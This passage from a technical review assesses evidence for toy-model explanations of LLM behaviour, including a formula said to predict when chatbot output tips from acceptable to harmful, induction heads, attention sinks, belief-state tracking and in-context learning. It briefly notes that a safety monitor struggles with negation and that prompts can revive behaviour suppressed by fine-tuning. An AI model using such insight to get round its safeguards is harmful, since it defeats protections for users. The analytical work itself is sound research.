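The main test on real LLMs used seven base models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. Johnson and Huo asked each one "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", plus a control question about the capital of France. For each question they wrote six acceptable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and six undesirable ones. B and D were the average vectors of these two sets of phrases in the model's second-to-last layer.

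They let the model write one token and averaged the vectors of the text so far. They predicted immediate tipping if this average had a larger dot product with D than with B, and delayed tipping otherwise. Excluding the control, the prediction was right in 19 of 21 cases. They compare this with guessing by coin flip, which would do as well about once in 9,000 tries.

A coin flip is too weak a baseline because most of the cases were immediate. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) describes an earlier version with six of the models, in which the formula got 16 of 18 cases right. Always guessing "immediate" would have got 13 right. If each case had a 13 in 18 chance of coming out right, 16 or more correct results would occur about 9% of the time. A fair baseline for the 21 cases requires knowing how many were actually immediate.

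Even the 9% assumes that the 21 cases are independent, but they come from putting three questions to seven related models. Models in the same family share training text, and all seven tests of a question use the same twelve phrases. In the earlier version, x had the same sign for all six models on the Earth question, and likewise on the vaccine question. The evidence is therefore closer to three observations than to 21. The choice of phrases also matters. When Johnson and Huo repeatedly resampled the six phrases on each side, the range of values for x included zero for most combinations of model and question.

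The prediction and the outcome may not be fully separate either, since the description of the method suggests that Johnson and Huo read the observed timing from the same vectors as the prediction. For the six smaller models, they also classified the generated sentences by meaning. The two methods disagreed in only two cases, but both involved negation, and difficulty with negation is a weakness in a safety monitor. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" share most of their tokens and have similar vectors.

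The bigger problem is that sorting the cases requires only the sign of x, which indicates whether the text so far is more like the acceptable phrases or the undesirable ones. Almost any theory in which a model's internal vectors reflect what it is about to write would predict that the sorting works. The spin calculation adds something new only when it predicts the length of the delay.

The evidence here is poor. For the vaccine question, Johnson and Huo predict in their February version that GPT-2 will write four acceptable outputs before tipping, and GPT-2 did start with acceptable output. But the prompt was closer to D than to B, so according to the derivation, tipping should be immediate. They had also rescaled all the vectors to the same length, which makes delayed tipping impossible. The formula gave a positive number only because its numerator and denominator were both negative. The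 21-case test uses the original vector lengths, but it scores only whether tipping is delayed, not for how long.

In a related PNAS Nexus paper, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, Johnson and Huo (2026) report that the formula predicts the type of shift in 94% of non-ambiguous cases across six models. This figure leaves out the ambiguous cases, where the formula was most likely to fail. The paper also reports that the differences between competing dot products grow by up to 617 times between the first layer and the second-to-last. Vectors usually get longer as they pass through a transformer, which enlarges dot products whatever the text is about. But in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, x grew 327 to 405 times for the contested questions and only 25 times for the control question about the capital of France, so longer vectors probably don't explain all of the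 growth.

### Applying the formula to chatbots

Nobody outside the companies can read the internal vectors of a commercial chatbot, so Johnson and Huo had to rely on indirect evidence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to risky prompts. It later tested ten chatbots with escalating conversations about violence, and the rate of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo match features of these results to terms in their formula. For instance, harm rates differed between topics, and the formula gives different values for different topics, but any explanation of harmful output would allow for such differences.

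They also calculated x for eight prompts from the first report, and all eight had the predicted sign. But they used Pythia's vectors, not ChatGPT's, and if all eight prompts came from examples of harmful answers, always predicting harm would have scored just as well.

Johnson and Huo's other evidence comes from chat logs that Stanford researchers released in March 2026. Eleven months earlier, the pair had published a version of the formula which implies that undesirable content in a conversation makes more of it likely. They tested this on 207,443 chatbot turns from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Undesirable turns were more common when more of the earlier conversation had been undesirable (an odds ratio of 4.7) and when the user's last message was undesirable (2.7). Conversation length made almost no difference.

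Publishing the prediction first counts in its favour. However, a conversation about a delusion is likely to contain undesirable content throughout, and that alone would make earlier content predict later content. Johnson and Huo argue that the ranking of the odds ratios rules out rival explanations, such as one in which only the latest message matters. But the size of an odds ratio depends on the units. One of these ratios compares different shares of a conversation and another two kinds of message, so a larger ratio need not mean a larger influence. The test also used message labels and no internal vectors, so it can't show that the formula's mechanism was at work.

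### Tests inside GPT-2 and Llama

Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, independently tested the spin picture, but not the tipping formula. They wrote down the energy function, or Hamiltonian, for each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 model. For 20 prompts, each with a right and a wrong ending, they calculated how strongly each head alone would favour the right ending and compared this with the whole model's preference.

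The best head had a correlation of −0.70, meaning that it pushed hardest against the right answer when the model most favoured that answer. Bhattacharjee and Lee report this as significant at the 0.001 level, but they picked the head from 144 candidates. With only 20 prompts, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one of 144 irrelevant heads would correlate at least this strongly.

They then removed the head while GPT-2 completed "Lions are carnivores. Cows are". With the head in place, GPT-2 wrongly scored "omnivores" 0.85 higher than "herbivores" on its internal scale. Removing a head that opposes right answers should have shrunk this error, but the error grew slightly, to 0.88. Removing a control head, which had shown little correlation, raised it to 1.72. Bhattacharjee and Lee write in their abstract that the removals confirm a causal link, but this experiment suggests otherwise.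 The calculation also feeds raw token vectors into a head in the middle of the network, where the actual inputs are vectors that earlier layers have changed.

A later experiment on a much larger base model gives better evidence that a simple internal quantity controls repetition. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, generated text from Llama-3.1-70B with one fixed prompt at 14 sampling temperatures. They used half the runs to find the direction in the model's internal vectors that best separated repetitive from varied text. In the other 140 runs, the average position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the amount of repetition. Much of that came from temperature, which affects both, but the correlation was still 0.57 after they subtracted the average at each temperature.

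They measured the position and the repetition over the same text, so this result is not a forecast. They also pushed the model's vectors along the direction while it generated text. At a sampling temperature of 1, the strongest push raised the share of repeated four-word sequences by 0.26 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.43). The direction therefore has some influence on repetition, at least for this prompt.

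The experiment gives less support to the theory behind it. Projecting attention onto the direction should produce a curved relation between the position at one step and the next, with a cubic term that keeps the position from growing without limit. Johnson and colleagues found that linear equations predicted the next position about as well as curved ones, so the cubic term made no clear difference. Adding the previous position improved the predictions by a median of 4.6%, which means the position carries some memory. The experiment didn't test the crossing formula.

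### Simple interactions before complex ones

The second group studied training. The Potts model that Rende, Gerace, Laio and Goldt linked to attention contains only pairwise interactions, so each token's effect on another is independent of the other tokens. Real text also contains higher-order interactions, which involve three or more tokens. For example, "hot" and "dog" each do little to raise the chance of "mustard" later in a sentence, but together they raise it a lot. A pairwise model cannot represent this combined effect.

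*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) tested whether transformers learn pairwise interactions between tokens first. Nobody can remove the higher-order interactions from a real corpus without changing the rest of it, so the researchers made artificial copies of one. They fitted simplified attention networks that could represent interactions only up to a chosen order, then sampled text from them. One copy reproduced the interactions between pairs, and others added interactions among larger groups.

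They trained an ordinary transformer on the real text and measured its error on the copies during training. The error stopped falling first on the copies with low-order interactions, while it kept falling on the higher-order copies. The test could have contradicted the spin description, because a transformer could have learned common three-word combinations as early as pairs.

Belrose and colleagues found a similar order in LLMs, in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They used artificial text to test versions of Pythia saved at different points in training. Some of the text matched only the frequencies of single tokens in the training data, and some matched the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tokens. A model that has learned only token frequencies should do well on the first kind of text, then get worse as it starts to predict structure that the text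 lacks. Pythia did well on the simpler text early in training and somewhat worse later. This also fits the "the the the" that Pythia writes very early in training.

Researchers have since found that Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that do not use standard attention, also learn longer and longer n-grams as they train. The order of learning therefore probably comes from the text and from gradient-based training, and it is not evidence that attention works like a magnet. The spin model is useful here for sorting the patterns in text by how many tokens they involve.

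The n-gram results also fit the random hierarchy model, in which networks learn nearby patterns before distant ones. A longer n-gram both reaches further back and involves more tokens, so n-gram results cannot show whether distance or the number of tokens matters more. The artificial copies could, because their pairwise interactions can link distant tokens. A transformer should learn a pair of tokens 20 places apart before an equally common and equally informative combination of three neighbours if the number of tokens matters more, and after it if distance does.

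## Looking inside real models for the mechanism a toy predicts

A toy can correctly predict a behaviour, such as the order in which networks learn patterns, and still be wrong about the mechanism behind it. The mechanism matters because it determines what happens in new cases. Two pupils may both answer that 12 × 12 is 144, one by long multiplication and the other from a memorised table, but only the first method works for 127 × 38.

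A stricter test is to work out which internal mechanism produces an effect in the toy, then look for that mechanism in a model trained on real text. Researchers mainly use two methods, probes and ablations. A probe is a simple formula, usually linear, fitted to predict some quantity from a network's internal vectors. Its score, R², is the share of the quantity's variation that the probe predicts on new text. A high score means the vectors contain the information, but the network may not use it. In an ablation, researchers disable a component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or its average, and measure what gets worse. This tests whether the network uses the component, though other components may make up for the loss.

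### A copying circuit from two-layer models

The best-known success began with a simplified network instead of simplified text. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed transformers with at most two layers, all of them attention layers. The two-layer models contained induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. For example, if a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction.

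1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token. At "Dursley", it adds the information that the token before was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in the second layer gives most of its weight to positions that follow a "Mrs", and so attends to "Dursley".
3. That head copies "Dursley" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

The circuit requires at least two layers because the attention score between two positions depends only on their vectors, and without the first head, the vector at "Dursley" contains no information about the preceding token. The circuit also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training, so it isn't a table of memorised phrases.

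Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They showed each model a random string of tokens twice and checked which heads attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Every model with more than one layer developed such heads in a narrow window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using a long context. The loss on the 500th token of a text went from less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th to about 0.4 below it.

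Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a head could use information about the previous token without help from another layer. If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and they did. Deeper models showed it earlier in training than before. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit of the longer context. The researchers did not ablate heads in their largest models and describe the evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

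### Present in large models, but doing a different job

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls later in a text, not by whether the model learns a task from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measures both in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They compared induction heads with heads that carry function vectors, which are compact representations of the task in the prompt. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrate one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the head's average output. If the right answer became more probable, the head was carrying information about the task.

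In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. But the two scores are correlated, so ablating the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters.

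The two-layer models correctly predicted a circuit in much larger models, but not how much of few-shot learning it would explain. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head mattered about equally, so ablations at that size alone would have misled researchers about models 100 times larger.

Induction heads may still help function vectors to form. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and no head changed in the opposite direction. But copying doesn't seem to be essential. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that discourages copying by excluding selected positions from the loss. The resulting model copied far less but still learned more abstract tasks from its context, without the usual sudden drop in loss. Excluding the same number of positions at random did not produce the same reduction in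 copying.

### Which texts produce induction heads

Researchers can use artificial data to find out which property of text makes induction heads form, because they can remove one property at a time. This is hard to do with real text, which contains repetition, grammar and topics all at once.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters followed by a ninth for the model to label. In-context learning improved when the ninth character's class appeared more often among the first eight, and when the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600. Models that learned in context were usually worse at remembering labels from training, but they could do both when class frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law. The experiment measured behaviour on images and did not look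 for induction heads.

Text from a single fixed Markov chain gives a network little reason to form them. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) explains that such text often lacks consistent repeated patterns, and the network can simply store the chain's probabilities. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, removed that option by drawing a new random chain for every text. The network then has to estimate the chain from the text itself. With k possible tokens, the best estimate of the probability that j follows i is

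(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k),

where N_i is the number of times that i has already been followed by another token, and c_ij is the number of times that token was j. For example, if k is 3, and B has followed A four times out of seven, the estimate is 5/10.

Two-layer transformers learned to make nearly optimal predictions. They first gave every token the same probability, then used each token's frequency in the text, and then quickly switched to counting pairs of adjacent tokens. By the end of training, their attention patterns matched the two steps of the induction circuit, except that the second head attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, rather than just one.

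Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition it takes for induction heads to form. They generated text from the word-pair statistics of a web corpus, varying the share of tokens that had already occurred in the same text (frequency) and how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before (reliability). At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed if reliability was 0.3 or higher. They did not form at any frequency tested when reliability was 0.1.

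The researchers also tried fully artificial Markov chains with 10,000 tokens. When repetition was frequent and reliable, induction heads formed in every chain where the current token affected the next one. Whether tokens fell into categories or followed Zipf's law mattered only near the threshold.

For real text, Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for when the heads appear:

number of training updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

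where B is the number of texts per update and C is their length in tokens. With 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each, this gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The formula is a fit to experiments and does not follow from a toy, but any toy account of induction heads should be able to reproduce it.

### Does the text need a hidden hierarchy?

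In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) instead propose that induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect all come from a single property of text. That property is a hidden hierarchy, in which a variable for the whole text influences local variables, and both influence the tokens. The Hydra effect is the tendency of later parts of a network to compensate when researchers remove an earlier part.

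Their argument starts from a standard result in probability. If Z is the hidden variable for the whole text, and separate passages give independent evidence about it, then

log p(Z | text) = log p(Z) + e₁ + e₂ + … − log p(text),

where each e is the evidence from one passage. Different heads can specialise in different terms of this sum. Each then provides its own estimate of Z, so the network can lose one and still do well, which would explain the Hydra effect. A function vector would be the network's running estimate of Z.

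The later steps are less secure. A good predictor must combine evidence from several passages, but the proof doesn't show that it must use induction heads. The proof of the Hydra effect assumes that a head's contribution averages to about zero once Z and the output of the other components are fixed. A head that carries evidence about Z would normally make a contribution that depends on Z, so this assumption needs more support than the paper gives.

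The first experiment compares two artificial sources. In the hierarchical source, each text has 128 tokens in 16 segments. The text has one of four global states, which influences the local state of each segment. The first six tokens of a segment depend only on the local state, the seventh is a fixed cue, and the eighth depends on both states, with a weight of 0.8 on the global one. The flat source has the same segments and cues but no global state. It draws the eighth token of each segment from the hierarchical source's probabilities, averaged over the four global states.

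Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers, with one model in each pair trained on the hierarchical source and the other on the flat one. All three phenomena appeared with the hierarchical source and stayed near zero with the flat one. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) ranged from 1.82 for the Hydra effect at the end of training to 4.46 for function vectors over all of training. Cohen's d here is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences, so a value of 4.46 means the result was very consistent across the ten pairs, but not necessarily that the function vectors were strong. When the researchers ablated whole layers instead of single heads, the difference in the Hydra effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

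The two sources differ in more than hierarchy. In the hierarchical source, the same global state influences the token after every cue, so the tokens that followed earlier cues help predict the next one. An induction head can exploit this repetition. In the flat source, earlier segments don't help with prediction. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the networks needed a hierarchy or just a useful context.

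### The comparison with OLMo-1B

The second experiment used models with 17 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of text. One model learned from a flat n-gram source, and another from a grammar that builds documents out of sections, paragraphs and sentences, with a different set of common words in each document. Rohweder and colleagues compared both with training checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural text and has about 60 times as many parameters.

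| | Flat n-gram model | Grammar model | OLMo-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads | did not form | formed at about 6,000 steps | formed, with a similar curve |
| Function vectors | no in-context learning observed | strengthened from about 6,000 steps | not measured |
| Hydra effect, whole layers | absent | present, stronger than in OLMo-1B | present |

They left out function vectors in OLMo-1B to save computing power, so the comparison with natural text covers only two of the three phenomena. For the Hydra effect, the comparison uses the whole-layer measure that gave the weaker result in the first experiment. Yin and Steinhardt's results leave little doubt that real models have function vectors, but they don't show that hierarchy produces these vectors.

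The grammar has the same problem as the first hierarchical source. Each document has its own common words, so a model can improve by learning them from the context. The n-gram source uses the same probabilities for every text.

Rohweder and colleagues write that their first experiment establishes "the absolute necessity of hierarchy" for all three phenomena. Edelman and colleagues had already published a counterexample for induction heads, which form even though each of their texts has only one hidden variable, the table of transition probabilities, and no local variables beneath it. Rohweder and colleagues define a hierarchy as having at least two levels, so these texts are not hierarchical. The repetitive Markov chains of Aoyama and colleagues are another counterexample.

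All of these experiments are consistent with a weaker claim that induction heads form when texts have regularities of their own that a network can learn only from the context. Neither Edelman and colleagues nor Aoyama and colleagues measured function vectors or the Hydra effect, so hierarchy could still be necessary for those. Training the same 17-million-parameter model on flat text with a new n-gram table for every document would test this directly.

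### Where attention goes when a head has nothing to do

Many attention heads in LLMs put much of their attention on the first token of a text, even when it is only a start marker. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) reproduced it with a toy task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each text begins with a start marker and continues with characters from a Markov chain based on Shakespeare. After a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character instead copies the one before that letter or space, so "ht" is followed by another "h".

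A one-layer transformer trained on this task needs its attention head only after those three characters, when the head attends to the character to copy. At all other positions the head isn't needed, but its attention weights must still sum to one, so it puts them on the start marker, whose value vector (what the head would copy from that position) has become very small. These two changes reinforce each other during training. More attention on the marker increases the benefit of shrinking its value vector, and a smaller value vector makes attending to the marker less harmful.

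If this explanation holds for LLMs, the same head should be active on some kinds of text and dormant on others. Guo and colleagues found a clear example in Llama 2-7B, a head in layer 16 that is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia. They also used saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B to check four patterns during training.

| Pattern during training | Toy, theory | Toy, experiment | OLMo-7B |
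| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The start marker's lead in attention score grows logarithmically | yes | yes | inconclusive |
| Its value vector keeps shrinking | yes | yes | yes |
| Its main internal vector grows linearly | inconclusive | yes | yes |
| All other tokens give it nearly the same attention score | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is the most valuable because nobody had documented the pattern it describes before. Attention sinks themselves were already well known, so reproducing them was a postdiction.

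The explanation also implies that sinks should disappear if the attention weights no longer have to sum to one. Guo and colleagues confirmed this in the toy by replacing softmax, the step that makes the weights sum to one, with ReLU. They discuss this change for LLMs but don't test it. They do cite concurrent work by Gu and colleagues (2024), who prevented sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters by replacing softmax with a sigmoid. Attention sinks are therefore one of the few cases in which both observations of real models and changes to them support a toy's mechanism.

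### Keeping track of a hidden state

Hidden Markov models (HMMs) lead to the prediction that a network must represent the belief state, whichever attention heads compute it. The belief state is the set of probabilities that someone reading the HMM's output would give to the hidden states, updated after each word. Suppose there are two states, weather and sport, and the reader starts at 50% for each. The word "rain" has a probability of 0.7 in the weather state and 0.2 in the sport state. Seeing it raises the probability of weather to 0.35/0.45, or 78%. If the source switches state 10% of the time, the probability that the next word comes from the weather state is 72%.

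When an HMM has three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that a reader can reach often form an intricate pattern. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on HMM output and used a linear probe to recover this pattern from the transformers' internal vectors. The result is informative because a network that represented only next-token probabilities would not distinguish belief states that give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens.

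In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in six open LLMs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters, in the form "F Q V F Q", generated by one of 40 HMMs. They designed 30 of the HMMs for the study, so the LLMs had almost certainly not seen those in training. Across models and HMMs, linear probes reached a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

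Those scores are high partly because the task is easy for a probe, since each position has a vector with thousands of entries and a belief state has only a few. When Balcells and colleagues fed Qwen letters drawn independently at random, probes for belief states based on the last few letters still scored surprisingly high for three of four example HMMs. The comparison with next-token probabilities is better evidence. For each HMM, theory gives how much information in the belief state a linear formula cannot recover from those probabilities. In one family of HMMs the amount is zero, and the LLM's vectors gave no advantage over the probabilities. For the other HMMs, the measured advantage closely followed the theoretical amount, with correlations of at least 0.85 in all but one set of comparisons.

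Balcells and colleagues also replaced the vectors at the last ten positions with vectors for a different belief state. The LLMs' predictions moved towards those the new belief state implied, most clearly when the change was in the last third of the layers. Inserting random belief states did not have this effect. A belief state also determines the next-token probabilities, so its information about the next token could account for the whole effect. It is still unknown whether the rest of the belief state influences predictions of later tokens.

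The prompts in these experiments were toy text, and the researchers had chosen HMMs that LLMs predict well. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program nudged its internal vectors in one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the documents.

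A probe for the belief state over the eight directions reached an R² of 0.49 in this model. A control model, trained on documents where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same test documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the directions, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect what the model learned about the ring. As the theory predicts, this advantage disappeared before the first switch in each document, where information about the ring can't help.

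Jerpelea also looked at the average internal vector for each of the eight directions. These averages formed a ring, partly because vectors just after a switch still carried traces of the neighbouring direction. Using only text before the first switch removed the visible ring. A more sensitive analysis still ranked the true order first among all 2,520 possible rings, but did not do so in either control model.

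The evidence is much thinner for natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that might represent belief states, without knowing in advance what the hidden states would be, and found 13 candidates. If a group represents a mixture of states, the mixture should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five candidates passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

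Only one of the five also responded well to steering, in which Levinson pushed the model's vectors towards one state and checked whether the text changed to match. Its states seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person writing. But its steering score was only 0.42, against 0.36 for a random group, and it had failed the prediction test on text that mixed the states, where a belief state should help most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. There is now good evidence that LLMs can track the hidden state of an HMM in their prompt, but not that they represent the topics or grammar of ordinary text in this way.

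### Parsing, and the many ways to do it

In a grammar, the hidden state is a tree. A network could learn to write grammatical sentences from the statistics of nearby tokens alone. To make this difficult, Allen-Zhu and Li used PCFGs that produce sentences of hundreds of tokens in which short stretches are ambiguous, in the first instalment of *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Standard parsers handle such sentences with dynamic programming, which finds the possible parses of short stretches and combines them into parses of longer ones. GPT-style models learned these grammars accurately. Probes recovered the hidden symbols and the boundaries between phrases, and the models' attention patterns resembled the flow of information in dynamic programming.

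In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on data generated from trees of fixed shape, either to name the root or to fill in missing tokens. For these trees, an exact algorithm gives the probability of every hidden symbol, and the correlations above any chosen level can be removed. The transformers came close to the exact probabilities. They learned the levels of the tree one after another during training, and each successive layer of the network handled longer distances.

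Rohweder and colleagues found something similar in their 17-million-parameter grammar model. They fitted a probe so that distances between words' vectors matched distances in the parse tree. In the middle layers, it recovered about 90% of the links between words. Hewitt and Manning (2019) had designed this probe for real models and used it to recover English parse trees from BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Their result supports the idea that networks trained on real text represent syntax, but it doesn't show that they compute it with the toy's algorithm.

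Even on a single toy language, networks may not share an algorithm that anyone can recognise from their parts. In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a language of nested brackets, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket and the depth of nesting is limited. Attending from each position to the last unclosed bracket is a natural way to solve the task, but they proved that a network can still solve it when a layer's attention pattern is almost random. In their experiments, ordinary training produced very different solutions, even when they severely restricted the architecture.

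Finding a toy's attention pattern in an LLM is therefore weak evidence until an ablation shows that the behaviour depends on the pattern, and failing to find it does not refute the toy. This is less of a problem for predictions about the information a network must represent, such as its belief state, because they don't depend on which heads compute it.

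## Testing in-context learning as inference about a hidden topic

If LLMs can track the hidden state of an HMM in a prompt, they might also use the examples in a few-shot prompt to infer a hidden task. Researchers can test this by changing the examples and seeing how the answers change, without looking inside the model.

The best-known version of the idea comes from Xie and colleagues, who gave each of their HMM-generated documents a hidden concept. One concept might be the short biography, which usually moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model has to infer the concept to predict the text well, and it uses the same skill on a few-shot prompt. In the prompt about Einstein, Gandhi and Marie Curie, the examples look like pieces of biographies, so the model continues with a nationality. On this account, the model only uses the examples to identify a task it already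 knows, rather than learning a new one from them.

### How the evidence adds up

The model's prediction is an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of a concept given the prompt. If the examples are independent, each one multiplies the odds between two concepts by a likelihood ratio, the example's probability under one concept divided by its probability under the other. If the right concept starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against a rival, and each example is four times as probable under the right concept, five examples bring the odds to about even.

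| Examples in the prompt | Odds for the right concept | Its probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.064 | 6% |
| 5 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 7 | 16.4 | 94% |
| 10 | 1,049 | 99.9% |

Five examples bring the two concepts level, because 4⁵ is 1,024. The model should seem to ignore the first few examples and then change its answers quickly. (Some researchers use the same arithmetic to explain why behaviour that fine-tuning suppressed can return when a prompt supplies enough evidence for it.)

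Few-shot prompts, however, are unlike ordinary text. A real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are improbable under every concept and can mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues therefore need a distinguishability condition, which requires that for every rival concept, the average evidence against it in one example be greater than the most misleading evidence that the start of the example and the separator could add. If the condition holds, the predictor's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows.

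The condition explains why longer examples should help. Evidence here is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Suppose each token supplies 0.25 units and the join could add up to 1 unit of misleading evidence. A three-token example supplies 0.75 units, which may not be enough, while a five-token example supplies 1.25, which is enough. Every token in the example counts, including those in the input.

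### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues built a small dataset called GINC to check that networks behave this way. It has 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens, generated from five equally likely concepts. Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads one token at a time) on GINC and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each.

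Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of the longest length, a 4-layer transformer got 60% right, a 16-layer one 85% and an LSTM 96%. In-context learning disappeared when the training data came from a single concept. It also disappeared when the data came from random transitions, so variety alone was not enough. In-context learning also failed when the prompt came from a concept absent from training.

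Xie and colleagues also report that larger models learned better in context even at the same pretraining loss, but the evidence is weak. The 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same validation loss and scored 81% and 85%, though their error bars overlap, and the difference vanished with a vocabulary of 150. Model size plays no role in the theory, which assumes a model that fits the training text perfectly.

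Two of the best-known matches with real LLMs are postdictions, because other researchers had already reported both effects in GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy on GINC by 10 to 40 points, and in some settings a prompt with no examples beat a prompt with a few. The theory doesn't clearly explain the effect of order. It approximates the probability of a prompt by a product with one factor per example, and reordering the factors doesn't change the product, so much of the variation may come from the 4-layer network's imperfect training.

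The theory also makes predictions that could be tested on real models. Longer examples should help, and the examples' inputs should matter as well as their labels.

### Random labels

Three months later, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) published *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, which tested what the examples in a prompt contribute. They ran six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each model chose answers in two ways. The "direct" method picks the most probable label given the input, and the "channel" method picks the label that makes the input most probable. Prompts normally had 16 examples.

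They changed one part of the examples at a time.

| Change to the examples | Effect on performance |
| --- | --- |
| Random labels from the right set | falls by 0 to 5 points |
| Inputs replaced by unrelated sentences | falls by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups |
| Labels replaced by random English words, direct method | falls by 5 to 16 points |
| Labels replaced by random English words, channel method | falls by 0 to 2 points |
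| Inputs only, or labels only | about as bad as no examples, or worse |

The large effect of the inputs supports the Bayesian account, which predicted that inputs carry evidence about the task. The small effect of random labels also seems at first to fit. If film reviews randomly labelled "positive" or "negative" are enough to identify the task, the model can label the next review using what it learned in pretraining.

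However, if a predictor computed the posterior, random labels would also raise the probability it assigns to random labelling. Suppose it compares ordinary sentiment labelling, in which 90% of labels are right, with a concept in which a coin flip decides each label. If eight of sixteen labels are right, the evidence multiplies the odds in favour of ordinary labelling by (0.9/0.5)⁸ × (0.1/0.5)⁸, or about 1/3,500. The predictor's accuracy should then fall towards chance unless its prior odds favoured ordinary labelling by far more than 3,500 to 1. They may well have, since people rarely publish lists of randomly labelled reviews, but nobody has measured them. The theory can therefore fit either almost no drop in accuracy or a large one, depending on the strength of the prior.

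Results also varied somewhat around these averages. Random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. When every label was wrong, GPT-J's classification performance fell by nearly 10 points, though it still did better than with no examples. Min and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so the results may not apply to open-ended writing.

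### Flipped labels

Swapping the labels systematically is a harder test, because the examples then contradict what the model learned in pretraining. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) labelled positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive", and made similar swaps in five other two-way classification tasks. Each prompt had 16 examples per class. Answers were scored against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get 0%.

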